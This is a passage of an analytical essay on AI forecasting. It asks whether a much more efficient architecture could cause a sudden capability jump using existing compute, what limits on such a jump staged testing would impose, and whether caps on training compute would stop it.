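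Ho and Davidson disagree more about the argument than about the outcome. Ho sees about a 15 percent chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. Davidson sees a 10 to 40 percent chance of at least that much progress in under a year without more hardware, and expects compute bottlenecks to matter mainly in the later stages of an explosion.

### What a much better architecture could do with existing compute

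A lab that found a much more efficient architecture would already own the chips to use it at full scale. It would also have good reason to, because AI companies, as Amodei argues, use efficiency gains to train smarter models for the same money rather than equally good models for less.

Suppose the new architecture is worth ten times the compute at frontier scale, about the size of the largest gains that Amodei says labs occasionally find. By OpenAI's convention, quoted in *GPT 4.5*, each whole number in the GPT series stands for a 100-fold increase in compute, so a tenfold gain would be half a generation, like the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that algorithms improve about fourfold a year. If frontier compute also grows 4.1-fold a year, a tenfold gain equals about ten months of ordinary progress, and a 1,000-fold gain equals about two and a half years.

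Doubt would spread such a gain over time. The lab would first spend months on tests, and its first full-scale version would probably be poorly tuned and run on slower code than the architecture it replaced. A cautious lab might adopt only part of the design, as developers of hybrid attention models have done. The lab's other work would continue during the tests, so the new model would replace a better one than the lab had when they began. Rivals might also catch up quickly. Denain and Wu point out that ideas spread through publications and rumours, and that knowing something is possible helps competitors decide where to focus. A second lab could skip some of the tests that the first had to run.

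These delays would matter less if the architecture's advantage grew with scale, because most of the benefit would then come at the end. The table compares a constant tenfold gain with a gain that doubles with each tenfold increase in the new model's compute and reaches tenfold in the full run. For each new model, it gives the size of the old-architecture run needed to match it, as a share of the old frontier run.

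| Size of the new model's run | Equivalent old run, constant gain | Equivalent old run, growing gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.125% |
| 1% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 100% | 50% |
| 100% | 1,000% | 1,000% |

If the gain is constant, the largest test model is already as good as the lab's best existing model, and the lab could release it months before the full run ends. If the gain grows with scale, the largest test model is still clearly worse than the best existing one, but the full run produces a model as good as one trained with 20 times as much compute. Nobody outside the lab would see an improvement until the full run was done.

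The lab itself would be less surprised. Each step in the growing case is proportionally the same size, a factor of 20, so a team that measured compute-equivalent gains of 1.25, 2.5 and 5 in its three tests could predict a gain of 10 in the full run, but it would be unsure whether the trend would continue. A sceptical lab might insist on another test at 30 percent of frontier scale, but that would only delay the step, because the rest of the gain would still come with the full run. Labs publish little about their tests, so progress that looks gradual to their researchers could look sudden to everyone else.

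All of this assumes that a new architecture needs about as much compute as today's largest models. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like algorithms, expects powerful AI to come from a new paradigm that needs far less compute. If he is right, researchers could test a complete system quickly, without working up to frontier scale through a long series of models.

For example, if a full-size system took 10^23 FLOP to train, one run would cost about $220,000 at Denain and Wu's prices and occupy 700 H100s for about a week. The 70,000 chips in the estimate above could do 100 such runs at once, so a lab could try hundreds of variations within a month. A frontier run on those chips would also use about 1,800 times as much compute as the new system needed. If the new design benefited from extra compute, the lab could make a very large jump as soon as it was convinced, without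 building anything first.

Low costs would also make the paradigm easier for others to find. Many university groups could afford a run of that size, yet nobody has found such a design, which is some evidence that it doesn't exist or is hard to discover. It could be hard to discover because several new ideas must be in place before any of them helps, in which case years of failed tests would give little warning. Experience with transformers can't settle this, because most of the tested designs were modifications of the transformer, and Byrnes expects something quite different.

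The answer also affects whether limits on large training runs could prevent a sudden jump. Forethought's notes argue that scale-dependent gains would make a proposed international cap of 10^24 FLOP per run more effective than people had assumed, because algorithms would improve more slowly below it. Barnett found that compute caps alone would probably not dramatically slow the invention of new algorithms, although the largest benefits of some inventions would remain out of reach. If Byrnes is right, however, developers could train the decisive system without reaching the cap.
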